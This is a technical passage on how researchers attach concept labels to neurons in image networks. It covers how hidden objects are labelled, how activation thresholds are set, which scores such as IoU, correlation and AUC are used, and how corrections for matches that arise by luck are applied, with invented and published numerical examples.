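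The second check also accepts only concepts that are dominant in the picture, so a small car at the end of a street may count as absent even when nothing blocks it. A neuron that responds to distant cars would then seem to be active on pictures without cars.

Leaving out has a precedent in a test of programs that divide pictures into objects. In Touska, Fagginger Auer and colleagues (2026), *OrthoRF*, some test images contain four simple shapes that may overlap. The usual labels mark occluded regions with −1, and the evaluation skips those pixels. Touska and colleagues find this less fair, particularly for boundaries and overlaps, so they also made a full mask for each shape. They then read out the objects from the same trained network in two ways. One assigns each pixel to a single object, and the other allows several. The scores are average IoUs between the true and predicted masks:

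| | Occluded regions left out | Full shapes counted |
|---|---|---|
| One object per pixel | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Several objects per pixel | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The two readouts differ only where shapes overlap, so they look equally good when the −1 labels exclude the occluded regions. The result also shows that a network can fill in the hidden part of a shape. A channel that is active behind an occluder therefore isn't necessarily wrong, and counting those pixels as absent could penalise a true link. But four simple shapes are much easier to complete than real objects, and it is unclear how common such completion is in networks trained on photographs.

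Leaving out pixels is safer than leaving out whole images. Suppose a bush covers 200 pixels, 40 of them in front of a car whose full mask has 100, and a channel is active on exactly the bush. With full masks, its IoU for "car" is 40/260, or 15%. If the evaluation skips the 40 shared pixels, no overlap remains and the IoU is zero, while the 60 car pixels still in view count against the link. When a label applies to the whole image, leaving out the image discards all of its evidence.

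An older method applied a similar idea to the evidence within one picture. Wang and colleagues looked for parts of vehicles, such as windows, using "visual concepts", which are groups of similar activation patterns across all the channels of a layer. Most visual concepts correspond to a small piece of a vehicle, and up to 45 of them vote for each part. A vote is positive if the concept's response is more typical of places with the part than of places without it. The method ignores negative votes, on the principle that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", so a hidden wheel can't stop it from finding the window above.

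Suppose the votes for a window are 2, 1 and −4, where the −4 comes from a wheel hidden behind a rubbish bin. The total is −1, but it rises to 3 if negative votes are ignored. In a picture with no window, votes of 1, −2 and −3 total −4, which rises to 1 if negative votes are ignored. Ignoring them therefore helps when the wheel is hidden, but it also raises the score when the window is missing. On vehicles without occluders, when the size of the parts was unknown, the method's average detection accuracy was 53.1%, compared with 55.5% for a deep network trained to find the same parts. Wang and colleagues report that the method outperformed deep networks when much of the vehicle was hidden.

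Their method can sometimes detect a completely hidden part from the parts around it, which is useful for finding cars in traffic. But if it were used to label images for naming neurons, it would mark unseen windows as present, which is the same problem as with the simulator's list.

### An invented example: the truck neuron

The numbers in this example are invented. A probing dataset has 10,000 images, and 1,000 of them contain trucks. One neuron is active on exactly those 1,000. Cars are visible in 1,200 images and completely hidden behind trucks in another 800:

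| | Images with a truck | Images without a truck |
|---|---|---|
| Car visible | 100 | 1,100 |
| Car hidden behind the truck | 800 | 0 |
| No car | 100 | 7,900 |

We can judge whether the data supports the false link from this neuron to "car" by comparing the concept share with the base rate, the fraction of all counted images that contain the concept. If the neuron's activity were unrelated to the label, the two would be about equal.

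| Images with hidden cars | Concept share | Base rate | Share divided by base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept as present | 900/1,000 = 0.90 | 2,000/10,000 = 0.20 | 4.5 |
| Counted as absent | 100/1,000 = 0.10 | 1,200/10,000 = 0.12 | 0.8 |
| Left out | 100/200 = 0.50 | 1,200/9,200 = 0.13 | 3.8 |

Counting the hidden cars as present makes the truck neuron look like an excellent car detector. Counting them as absent removes the false link, because cars are then slightly rarer among the images that activate the neuron than in the full dataset.

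Leaving the images out preserves most of the false link, even though it seems cautious. All 800 excluded images contain a truck and none shows a car, so removing them discards most of the images in which the neuron is active and no car is visible. The share of truck images that show a car rises from 10% to 50%. Because the exclusion depends on the occluder, which is what the neuron responds to, the remaining images are no longer a fair sample of the neuron's activity.

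IoU for "car" is 43% if hidden cars count as present, 5% if they count as absent, and 8% if their images are left out. Leaving the images out gives only a slightly higher IoU than counting the cars as absent because the neuron is still inactive on 1,100 images with visible cars, which lowers the score. Leaving images out is riskier with methods that look mainly at the images that activate a neuron, such as CLIP-Dissect and BrainExplore.

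### An invented example: the car neuron

Counting hidden objects as absent did best with the truck neuron, but a high cut-off can make it reject a true link. In a second invented dataset, 1,000 images contain cars. At least half of the car is visible in 600 of them, between 10% and 50% in another 300, and less than 10% in the last 100. A neuron that really does respond to cars is active on the first 900 and on nothing else. A less sensitive neuron is active only on the 600 images where at least half of the car shows. Their IoUs for "car" are:

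| Rule | Car neuron | Less sensitive neuron |
|---|---|---|
| No cut-off, all cars present | 900/1,000 = 0.90 | 600/1,000 = 0.60 |
| Cut-off 50%, the rest absent | 600/900 = 0.67 | 600/600 = 1.0 |
| Cut-off 50%, the rest left out | 600/600 = 1.0 | 600/600 = 1.0 |
| Cut-off 10%, the rest absent | 900/900 = 1.0 | 600/900 = 0.67 |

If cars less than 50% visible are labelled absent, the car neuron's IoU falls by a third because it recognises 300 of them. Someone who accepted only links with an IoU above 0.7 would reject this neuron and accept the less sensitive one.

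Leaving out the 400 images gives both neurons a perfect score. This avoids penalizing the car neuron, but it hides that only one of them detects partly hidden cars and that both fail on cars that are barely visible.

A 10% cut-off, with objects below it counted as absent, suits the car neuron perfectly. It would also have removed the truck neuron's false link, because the cars in that example were completely hidden. A low cut-off is probably the best single choice for a first pass. But the fit is perfect here only because the invented neuron stops responding at exactly 10%, and with a real neuron that point is one of the things researchers want to find out. The same cut-off lowers the less sensitive neuron's score to 0.67, although that neuron responds to cars too.

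### Several cut-offs and matched occluders

No single rule is best, so researchers should report each link under several cut-offs, such as 5%, 25% and 50%. For each cut-off, they should give one score that counts the object as absent from the remaining images and another that leaves those images out. They should choose the cut-offs before looking at the results so that they can't pick one that favours a link they like. If a link passes under every combination, it doesn't depend on how they treat hidden objects. Links that pass only when hidden objects keep their labels, or only when the images containing them are left out, need further checking.

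Reporting the response rate separately for each range of visible fractions also helps, because it requires no cut-off for presence. The car neuron responds to 100% of cars that are at least 50% visible, 100% of those between 10% and 50% visible, and none of those below 10%. The truck neuron responds to 8% of images with a visible car and 100% of those with a hidden one. A response that grows as the object disappears strongly suggests that the neuron responds to the occluder, though the occluder may instead be covering something that suppresses the neuron.

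Matching images by occluder tests this more directly. Researchers divide the images into those with a truck and those without, then check within each group whether the neuron is active more often when a car is present. For the truck neuron, a car makes no difference in either group, because the neuron is active on every image with a truck and on none without. The false link to "car" disappears under all three rules, even if the hidden cars keep their labels.

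A true link passes the same test. In the truck neuron's dataset, a neuron that responds to every visible car would be active on all 100 truck images that show a car and on none of the 100 that contain no car.

Matching requires someone to label the trucks in all the images, including trucks that hide nothing. It also requires enough truck images without a car. If every truck in the dataset hid a car, the comparison would be impossible, and a rule that required it would leave any true link to "car" untested among the truck images. The trucks should also be of similar size in the images, because a truck that hides a whole car is probably closer to the camera than one that doesn't. Otherwise, a neuron that responds only to large trucks would still seem to prefer images whose labels list a car.

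Matching images by occluder also does not help when a neuron responds to an object's surroundings, such as the keyboard beside a mouse. Researchers would have to match the images for keyboards too.

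## Setting the activation threshold

Most neurons do not switch cleanly on or off. The crosswalk neuron from the Concept Induction experiments produced activations between 0 and 10.90, so someone had to choose a threshold above which an activation counts as a response. Raising the threshold excludes many weak responses to other things, but it also excludes weak responses to the concept itself, such as those to a crosswalk half covered by a bus.

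### Zero, a share of the maximum or a top percentile

Researchers mostly use one of three rules. They call a neuron active when its activation is above zero, when it exceeds some share of the highest recorded activation, or when it falls in a top percentile, such as the top 0.5% of positions in Network Dissection. The rules treat rare and common concepts differently.

Suppose a neuron responds to a single concept. Its activation is about 10 on half of the images with the concept and about 4 on the other half. On images without the concept, its activation is between 0 and 1 for a fifth of them and exactly 0 for the rest. The probing dataset has 10,000 images, and the concept appears in either 10 or 2,000 of them.

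| Active means | Rare: concept share | Rare: response rate | Common: concept share | Common: response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 0.5% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Above 20% of the maximum | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Above 60% of the maximum | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Top 5% of images | 2% | 100% | 100% | 25% |

A threshold of zero counts about 2,000 faint responses as active, along with only ten real ones. The percentile rule always marks 500 images as active, which is far too many for the rare concept and too few for the common one. It works best when the concept appears in about the same fraction of images as the rule marks active.

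A threshold set as a share of the maximum activation treats both concepts alike, but it depends on a single image. If one odd image gave an activation of 25, the 20% threshold would rise from 2 to 5 and the response rate would drop to 50%. The rule also fails when the dataset contains no examples of the neuron's concept. The highest activation is then about 1, so anything above 0.2 counts as active and the neuron gets a name based on noise. The percentile rule also fails in this case.

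Zero is a natural threshold only for neurons that end in a ReLU, a function that replaces negative inputs with zero. Other neurons can have strongly negative activations, and zero may fall in the middle of their range.

Some methods use two thresholds and ignore the images in between. *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (2023) treated images with at least half of the highest activation as positive examples, and tried either all the remaining images or only those with zero activation as negative examples. Dalal and colleagues later used thresholds of 80% and 20% of the maximum, which they described as ad hoc. *Neurosymbolic Hidden Neuron Analysis in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a tutorial from the same group (Dalal, Sen Sarma and colleagues), defends the gap on the grounds that it gives the search a clear contrast and filters out marginal responses.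 However, the gap also excludes images that may contain some of the evidence against a false link.

### Several ranges, each with its own description

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, 2023) object to using any single high threshold because it captures only a small part of what a neuron does. Their method divides a neuron's non-zero activations into five consecutive ranges using k-means, an algorithm that puts each value in the group with the nearest average. It then uses the beam search of Mu and Andreas to search for the best logical formula for each range.

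Scoring every formula exactly in all five searches per neuron would take too long. La Rosa and colleagues therefore first compute an optimistic estimate of each formula's IoU and skip the formula if even that estimate is too low. In a test with a single range, this reduced the number of exact scores per neuron from about 39,700 to 129, and the time from over an hour to under two minutes.

La Rosa and colleagues applied the method to the last layer of ResNet-18, using ADE20K scenes and formulas of three concepts. The scores below are based on pixel counts. The last column gives the percentage of ranges in a sample of 128 neurons that they call unspecialised.

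| Range of activations | IoU | Concept share | Response rate | Unspecialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 27% | 54% | 34% | 93% |
| 2 | 15% | 49% | 18% | 37% |
| 3 | 12% | 33% | 16% | 1% |
| 4 | 10% | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 9% | 22% | 18% | 0% |
| Top 0.5% only | 8% | 15% | 18% | not given |

The lowest activation range has by far the best scores but the least informative labels. These labels are typically unions of colours, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", and the same few recur for most neurons. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks, every range received labels of this kind. They conclude that the search defaults to these labels when activations are random.

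A meaningless label can score this well by chance. If a label covers half of all pixels, an activation range covers a third, and the two are independent, they overlap on a sixth. The IoU is then (1/6)/(1/2 + 1/3 − 1/6), or 25%. That is close to the 27% in the table and much higher than the score of a typical label in the top range.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports that the clustered method gives better labels in every activation range, and concludes that explanation quality is no reason to disregard lower activations. This is unconvincing for the lowest range, where a high score means little. The same work describes the labels there as unspecialised and less important than the others. The middle ranges give a better reason to look below the highest activations, because almost none of them received default labels.

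The pattern differs in DenseNet-161, where La Rosa and colleagues studied a layer without ReLU. Ranges 1 and 5 were each unspecialised in only 5% of cases, while range 3, which contains the values near zero, was unspecialised in 95%. Strongly negative activations may therefore carry specific information that is lost when a threshold keeps only the highest activations.

Above the activation range that receives default labels, La Rosa and colleagues found that lower activations tend to match general concepts such as "building" or "sky", and higher ones more specific objects. One neuron matched streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. The lower activations also tended to lie around the object that the higher ones covered. This may partly be an effect of the method, because enlarging a coarse activation map surrounds every peak with a ring of intermediate values. A neuron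 that responds only to aeroplanes would then seem to respond weakly to sky. Labels from the lower ranges are useful for identifying possible links, but they need checking before anyone treats them as true links.

Across all five ranges, about 85% of neurons matched unrelated concepts, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found in the top range. One neuron matched a windmill, a closet and an amusement park at different activation levels. Some of the increase is expected, because five labels are more likely than one to include something unrelated. La Rosa and colleagues also warn that their judgement of which concepts are related is subjective.

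### What the middle of the range can reveal

A small experiment shows how the most activating images can fail to reveal something a network has learned. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained a network to distinguish white squares, ovals and hearts on a black background. In about 60% of the training images, position indicated the shape, with squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right.

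The six pictures that most activated the output neuron for "square" all showed large squares, which were not concentrated on the left. O'Mahony and colleagues then picked six pictures at random from those with an activation near zero. Three showed other shapes on the left, and the rest included squares that were not on the left. Position apparently affected the neuron's activation when the evidence from the shape was weak. Six pictures are weak evidence by themselves, but a comparison of the network's internal activations also suggested that it encoded position.

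The researchers then used such images to repair classifiers. They collected the training images with activations near zero, removed those with doubtful labels, grouped the rest by similarity and inspected the groups for a misleading pattern. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, one group consisted of blonde people with masculine features, whom the network had trouble classifying as blonde. The researchers retrained only the last layer on balanced data from the groups. In CelebA, this raised accuracy on the lowest-scoring group from 47.8% to 85.5% but reduced average accuracy by 4.5 points. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the lowest-scoring group rose from 68.4% to 87.8%, and average accuracy fell by less than 1 point.

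This is good evidence that images with activations near zero are an easy source of counterexamples. The same search might find landbirds on water and waterbirds on land for the water neuron. But O'Mahony and colleagues studied only output neurons, whose intended meaning is known, and left hidden neurons to future work.

### The error-margin study

Dalal and colleagues measured how false responses change with the threshold in their error-margin study, the source of the earlier "buffet" figures. They examined the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of a ResNet50V2 they trained to recognise ten kinds of scene. They used Concept Induction to find the three best labels for each neuron and collected pictures for each label from Google Images. They calculated the response rate from pictures found for the neuron's label and the false response rate from pictures that do not fall under it.

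They measured the false response rate at four thresholds: above 0, and above 20%, 40% and 60% of the highest recorded activation. They kept only labels with a response rate above 80% at the lowest threshold. To test whether the rates hold for other pictures, they repeated the measurement on 1,050 randomly chosen ADE20K images, after paying crowd workers to add missing labels. Each cell below gives the false response rate on Google pictures, then on ADE20K.

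| Label | Above 0 | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffet | 32.7% / 40.1% | 12.4% / 25.8% | 3.7% / 9.5% | 0.8% / 1.8% |
| Crosswalk | 28.2% / 21.5% | 6.8% / 16.4% | 1.5% / 9.8% | 0.5% / 2.9% |
| Central reservation | 85.0% / 44.9% | 58.0% / 34.3% | 19.7% / 14.9% | 2.9% / 3.8% |
| Building and dome | 78.2% / 26.2% | 45.1% / 5.9% | 14.6% / 0.9% | 2.6% / 0.0% |

Raising the threshold removes most false responses for every label. At a threshold of zero, some neurons hardly distinguish their labelled concept from anything else. For example, the neuron for "central reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a motorway) is active on 85% of the Google pictures of other things.

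Dalal and colleagues conclude that the Google rates are reliable upper estimates, because the ADE20K rates are mostly lower. That holds at the two lower thresholds. At the two higher ones it holds for only about half of the 33 labels, according to a count of the published rates:

| | Above 0 | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels with a higher rate on ADE20K | 5 | 5 | 15 | 18 |
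| Labels that passed the significance test | 13 | 15 | 21 | 23 |

The significance test was meant to identify labels whose rate is lower on ADE20K. Above 60%, only 15 labels have a lower rate, yet 23 passed, so at least eight passed even though their rate had risen. Crosswalk passed above 40%, even though its rate rose there from 1.5% to 9.8%. The test may have compared activations instead of rates. A second test included only the labels that had passed the first, so its low p-values add little evidence. The study shows convincingly that stricter thresholds reduce false responses on both sets of pictures, but a label's rate on one set does not reliably predict its rate on the other.

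### True responses that a high threshold loses

The study does not report how many images of a concept the stricter thresholds miss. Its tables, including the full versions in the appendix, give response rates only for a threshold of zero. A 60% threshold for "buffet" could therefore work very well or miss nearly every buffet.

The 2023 paper by Dalal and colleagues on the same network fills part of the gap for one neuron. The crosswalk neuron's highest activation was 10.90, so the 40% threshold is 4.36. Its median activation on crosswalk pictures, mentioned earlier, was 4.13, so more than half of those pictures fall below the threshold, although the neuron was active above zero on 91% of them. Raising the threshold from zero to 40% cuts the false response rate from 28.2% to 1.5%, but it also removes nearly half of the true responses, or more.

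As the activation threshold rises, partly hidden objects are probably among the first on which a neuron no longer counts as active. Suppose a car neuron's activation is proportional to the visible fraction of the car. With a threshold at 60% of the maximum, the neuron counts as inactive on every car less than 60% visible. It would seem to need most of a car, although it also responds, more weakly, to a car that is 30% visible. Researchers who measure response rates for several visible fractions should therefore repeat the measurement at several activation thresholds.

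A higher threshold does not remove every false link either. The truck neuron would keep its false link to "car" if the trucks that hide cars activated it at full strength. Raising it helps only when the neuron responds less to the wrong thing than to the right one.

### How many detections are wrong

Dalal and colleagues call the false response rate an "error margin" and claim that the 12.4% rate for "buffet" is also the largest share of detections that can be wrong. This confuses P(active | no concept) with P(no concept | active), as the earlier example of 10 buffets in 1,000 pictures showed.

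Bayes' rule connects the two. The share of wrong detections is 1 minus the concept share, so with p, r and f again standing for the base rate, the response rate and the false response rate,

P(no concept | active) = f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + rp)

The study gives f at every threshold but r only above zero, where it is 83.6%. That is enough for a lower bound. An activation above 20% of the maximum is also above zero, so r cannot be higher than 83.6% at the stricter thresholds, and a smaller r would only make the share of wrong detections larger. If 1% of images show a buffet, then above the 20% threshold at least

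0.12374 × 0.99 / (0.12374 × 0.99 + 0.83607 × 0.01) = 0.1225 / 0.1309 = 93.6%

of detections are wrong. The same calculation with other thresholds and base rates gives these minimum shares of wrong detections:

| Images that show a buffet | Above 0 | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| 10% | 78% | 57% | 29% | 8% |
| 50% | 28% | 13% | 4% | 1% |

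Even at the strictest threshold, about half of the detections are wrong if buffets appear in 1% of images. With ADE20K's false response rate of 1.8%, at least 68% would be wrong if the response rate to buffets is no higher there than on Google's images.

The original claim can still be true, but only for an unusual collection of pictures. The share of wrong detections is at most f when p is at least (1 − f)/(1 − f + r). For "buffet" above the 20% threshold, at least 51% of the pictures must therefore show a buffet.

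The tutorial by Dalal and colleagues defines the error margin differently, as the response rate minus the false response rate. This definition avoids the mistaken claim, but it is also a poor guide to the share of wrong detections. A neuron with rates of 99% and 19% has the same 80-point margin as one with rates of 81% and 1%. If the concept appears in 1% of images, 95% of the first neuron's detections are wrong, compared with 55% of the second's. The ratio of the two rates, about 5 for the first neuron and 81 for the second, is more useful for rare concepts.

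### Requiring several neurons at once

In the error-margin study, several neurons had the label "skyscraper" or something close to it. Dalal and colleagues tested a gating rule that counts a skyscraper as detected only if all the neurons in a group are active.

| Neurons that must be active | Response rate, above 0 | False response rate, above 0 | False response rate, above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
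| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% | 21.9% |
| 22 and 54 | 97.2% | 47.4% | 7.9% |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% | 0.9% |

The first two additions cut the false response rate almost in half and lose only 4 of every 100 skyscraper pictures. Adding neuron 26 halves that rate again but loses another 15. Combining neurons also works well for "pillow". Requiring neurons 3 and 50 together lowers the false response rate to 46.5%, from 61.3% and 66.8% for each alone, while the response rate stays at 97.6%.

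Combining neurons works less well than it would if they made their mistakes independently. On pictures without skyscrapers, neurons 22, 54 and 63 are active 54.9%, 70.4% and 51.6% of the time. If they were independent, all three would be active on 0.549 × 0.704 × 0.516, or 20%, of these pictures, but they are all active on 29.1%. Above the 20% activation threshold, the rate would be 1.2% if they were independent, but it is 3.0%. Some pictures may activate all three because they show other tall buildings or a city skyline. Adding more neurons of the same kind will not remove the mistakes they share.

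For a rare concept, even the strictest group is unreliable at a threshold of zero. If 1% of pictures show a skyscraper, 98% of the detections by neuron 22 alone are wrong, as are 94% of those by all four neurons together. If all four must exceed 20% of their maximum, at least 52% of detections are still wrong. We don't know how many skyscrapers that rule would find, because the study gives no response rates for thresholds above zero. The 80.6% may also be slightly optimistic, because Dalal and colleagues kept only groups that scored above 80% on those same pictures.

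Combining neurons 22, 54 and 63 gives a better skyscraper detector, but it does not make the labels of the individual neurons more accurate. Neuron 22 is still active on more than half of the pictures without a skyscraper, so the label "skyscraper" should be attached to the group instead of to neuron 22.

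## Scoring a link and deciding whether to accept it

After choosing the labels and the activation threshold, researchers need a score for how well a concept fits a neuron and a rule for deciding which scores to accept. Some popular scores can't distinguish the right concept from one that is far too broad. Even with a good score, comparing thousands of neurons with a thousand concepts will produce many close matches by chance.

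### Names that are too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron active only on pets. The probing dataset has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Proposed concept | Concept share | Response rate | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

"Animal" scores as high as "pet" on concept share, because every image that activates the neuron shows an animal. On response rate, "dog" and "cat" both tie with "pet". Only IoU ranks "pet" above all the other concepts.

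Oikarinen and colleagues proposed two checks for any score that measures the link between a neuron and a concept. Both start with the labels for the neuron's correct concept. The first deletes each label with a probability of one half, to imitate a concept that is too narrow. The second adds labels to random images until there are about twice as many, to imitate one that is too broad. A useful score should fall in both checks. They rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1 and counted any fall of more than 0.001. A score passed if it fell for more than 90% of neurons in both checks, on real neurons from vision and language models and on simulated neurons that match their concept perfectly.

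Of 18 scores, five passed:

- IoU.
- F1, the harmonic mean of concept share and response rate. It equals 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), so it always ranks links in the same order as IoU.
- Correlation between the list of activations and the list of labels. It needs no activation threshold.
- Cosine similarity, which is the same calculation without first subtracting each list's average.
- Area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). This suits labels that are probabilities. As the cut-off for calling the concept present falls, concept share rises and response rate usually drops, and the area under that curve is the score.

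The next table gives the percentage of real neurons for which some of the scores fell.

| Score | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Concept share | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Response rate | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUC, as in INVERT | 52.8% | 100.0% |
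| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |

Concept share never falls after doubling, because extra labels can only add the concept to more of the active images. Response rate falls for about half the neurons after the deletion, as expected by chance, because a random half of all dog photos activates a neuron about as often as the full set does. The AUC used by INVERT and by the benchmark on which LINE did so well has the same weakness, so a high AUC is little protection against a name that is too narrow.

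The five scores also passed when Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the randomly added labels, which broaden a concept artificially, with real broader and narrower categories from ImageNet. They stress that passing is only a minimum requirement.

### Why rare concepts cause the failures

Suppose a concept appears in 10 of 10,000 images and a neuron is active on exactly those 10.

| Score | Correct labels | 5 labels removed | 10 false labels added |
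|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Concept share | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Response rate | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| AUC, as in INVERT | 1 | 0.9998 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 99.95% | 99.9% |

Accuracy is the fraction of images on which activation and label agree. Even when half of the labels are false, activation and label agree on 9,990 images, nearly all of which lack the concept and don't activate the neuron. IoU excludes those images, so it falls by half no matter how rare the concept is.

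For a perfect neuron, doubling the labels lowers accuracy by exactly the concept's base rate. The drop is an easily noticed 10 percentage points for a concept in a tenth of the images, but only 0.1 points for a concept in one image in a thousand. Oikarinen and colleagues found that most of the failing scores likewise work on common concepts but not on rare ones. Rare concepts are the norm among both ImageNet classes and sparse autoencoder features.

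### Samples drawn from the strongest activations

Concept share is popular partly because raters only have to label the images that activate the neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues know of no human study that used a score that passes both checks. A common compromise is to label a sample made up of half strongly activating images and half random ones. When Oikarinen and colleagues tried this with 25 images from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones, doubling the labels lowered the correlation for only 60% of neurons, compared with 99.9% when the sample was uniform.

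A calculation explains most of this. If a concept appears in 1% of images, doubling puts a false label on another 1%. The score can change only if the 25 random images include at least one falsely labeled image, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%. In the simulation with perfect neurons, the score fell 22.6% of the time. For a concept in 0.1% of images, the calculation gives 2.5% and the simulation 2.7%.

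False links go undetected in such samples for the same reason. The 25 images that activate a road neuron most strongly might all show busy traffic, which fits the name "car". Cars in garages and showrooms would be evidence against that name, but they rarely appear among 25 random images.

Weighting can correct the bias. With 50,000 images, the top 0.2% is 100 images, so each of the 25 sampled from it stands for four, while each of the 25 drawn at random from the rest stands for 1,996. A single showroom in the random half then counts as almost 2,000 showrooms, so the score varies widely from sample to sample. The random half has to be much larger for the score to be reliable.

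### Neurons whose concepts are known

Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the scores on neurons with a known function, such as a classifier's output neurons. They used each score to rate every neuron-concept pair and measured how well it ranked the correct pairs above the incorrect ones. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives about 0.

| Score | Average result |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 |
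| Cosine similarity | 0.867 |
| AUPRC | 0.841 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.814 |
| Response rate | 0.804 |
| AUC, as in INVERT | 0.757 |
| Concept share | 0.672 |
| Correlation, half the sample from the strongest activations | 0.661 |

Concept share alone performs badly, as expected from the checks. But IoU performs only slightly better than response rate, which failed one of the checks, so the checks explain only part of the difference between scores. The best-performing scores use the raw activations. IoU first applies a threshold to classify them as active or inactive, and no single threshold suits every neuron.

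Cosine similarity is sensitive to constant shifts in activation, which its average result doesn't show. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in a model of bird species, its result dropped from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other scores stayed the same. Correlation avoids this problem by subtracting the mean first. In the same model, INVERT's AUC did slightly better than correlation (0.896 against 0.888), so the ranking of the scores isn't the same for every model.

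Correlation is probably the best default score. For the two simulated links described earlier, it is 0.58 for the regular concept and 0.12 for the rare one, which had a 90% response rate. The main doubt is whether hidden neurons behave like output neurons, which training has pushed towards one concept each.

### Where to put the cut-off

*Concept-Monitor* (Khan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) followed neurons through training and called a neuron "interpretable" if its best concept scored above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowered the number of interpretable neurons, and a high enough threshold left some layers with none. A claim that a third of a network's neurons are interpretable therefore means little without the threshold. Comparisons between layers depended less on the threshold, since later layers had more links to objects and scenes than earlier layers at most of the thresholds tested.

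The threshold also has to change with the naming method, as Khan and colleagues point out. Network Dissection's IoU threshold of 0.04 would accept almost every link if applied to INVERT's AUC, where chance level is 0.5.

The results of one experiment by Khan and colleagues could mean that their threshold was too low. They trained a network, removed 40% of its weights, reset the remaining weights to their random starting values, and repeated the cycle. The number of interpretable neurons rose as they removed more weights, even though every remaining weight was back at its untrained value. They conclude that removing weights can itself encode simple concepts such as colours, which is possible because training determined which weights they removed. A threshold low enough to accept accidental matches could also have contributed to the rise. Removing the same number of weights at random would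 help to distinguish these explanations.

Researchers can calibrate a cut-off on neurons whose concepts are known. For example, they can pick the value that keeps 90% of the correct pairings and report how many incorrect ones it also keeps, which lets them compare methods that score on different scales. But hidden neurons tend to match any concept less closely than output neurons do, so a cut-off calibrated on the output layer will probably reject many of the hidden neurons' true links.

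### Matches that arise by luck

A p-value is the probability of a score at least as high as the one observed if the neuron's activations were unrelated to the labels. The last hidden layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons, so a list of 1,200 concepts gives 2,457,600 possible links. Even if none of these links were real, about 24,600 would have a p-value below 0.01, or about 12 per neuron. INVERT's significance test has the same problem.

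A permutation test estimates the p-value without assuming any particular distribution of activations:

1. Calculate the score of the link.
2. Shuffle the concept's labels among the images, so that as many images as before have the label but at random, and calculate the score again.
3. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the fraction of all arrangements, including the original, that score at least as high as the original.

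In the earlier INVERT example, the neuron's activations are 9 and 4 on two dog images and 6, 2 and 1 on three others, which gives an AUC of 5/6. There are ten ways to choose which two of the five images are labeled "dog". Two of them give an AUC of at least 5/6, so the p-value is 0.2. Even a perfect AUC would give a p-value of 0.1, so five images are too few to rule out luck.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false acceptance below 5%, each p-value must be below 0.05/2,457,600, or about 2 in 100 million. A plain permutation test would need some 50 million shuffles per pair to reach that level. Another version needs only about a thousand shuffles. It records the highest score among all pairs in each shuffle and accepts the links that score higher than 95% of those maxima. However, a very rare concept can reach an extreme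 score by luck, which raises the threshold for every other concept.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the average share of false links among those accepted. Janik and Sankaran (2022), in *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization*, borrow it from genetics, where researchers screen thousands of genes for a few that matter. They screen directions in a network's activation space for their effect on its predictions, but the procedure works on any list of p-values:

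1. Sort the J p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the j-th smallest with 0.05 × j/J.
3. Find the last one that is below its limit, and accept it together with all the smaller ones.

For the p-values 0.001, 0.012, 0.035, 0.038 and 0.6, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The fourth p-value is the last one at or below its limit, so the procedure accepts the first four links, even though the third p-value is above its limit. Bonferroni accepts only the first link.

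Both corrections reject some true links, mostly those to rare concepts. Suppose a neuron is active on 5% of images and responds to a concept. The p-value is roughly the probability that at least as many of the concept's images would fall in that 5% by chance.

| Images with the concept | Of these, active | p-value | Bonferroni | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0.000000016 | accepts | accepts |
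| 5 | 5 | 0.00000031 | rejects | accepts if at least 16 pairs score this well |
| 10 | 5 | 0.000064 | rejects | accepts if at least 3,131 pairs do |
| 10 | 3 | 0.012 | rejects | accepts if about 565,000 pairs do |

Bonferroni rejects a neuron that responds to all five images of its concept. The third row shows how the other procedure works. About 157 pairs would have a p-value of 0.000064 or less by chance alone. If 3,131 pairs have one that low, chance would explain only about 5% of them, so most are probably not due to chance. However, the accepted list would contain about 157 false links, and nobody knows which ones they are. The usual guarantee also assumes independent tests, as Janik and Sankaran note, but tests for "car" and "road" on the same images are not independent.

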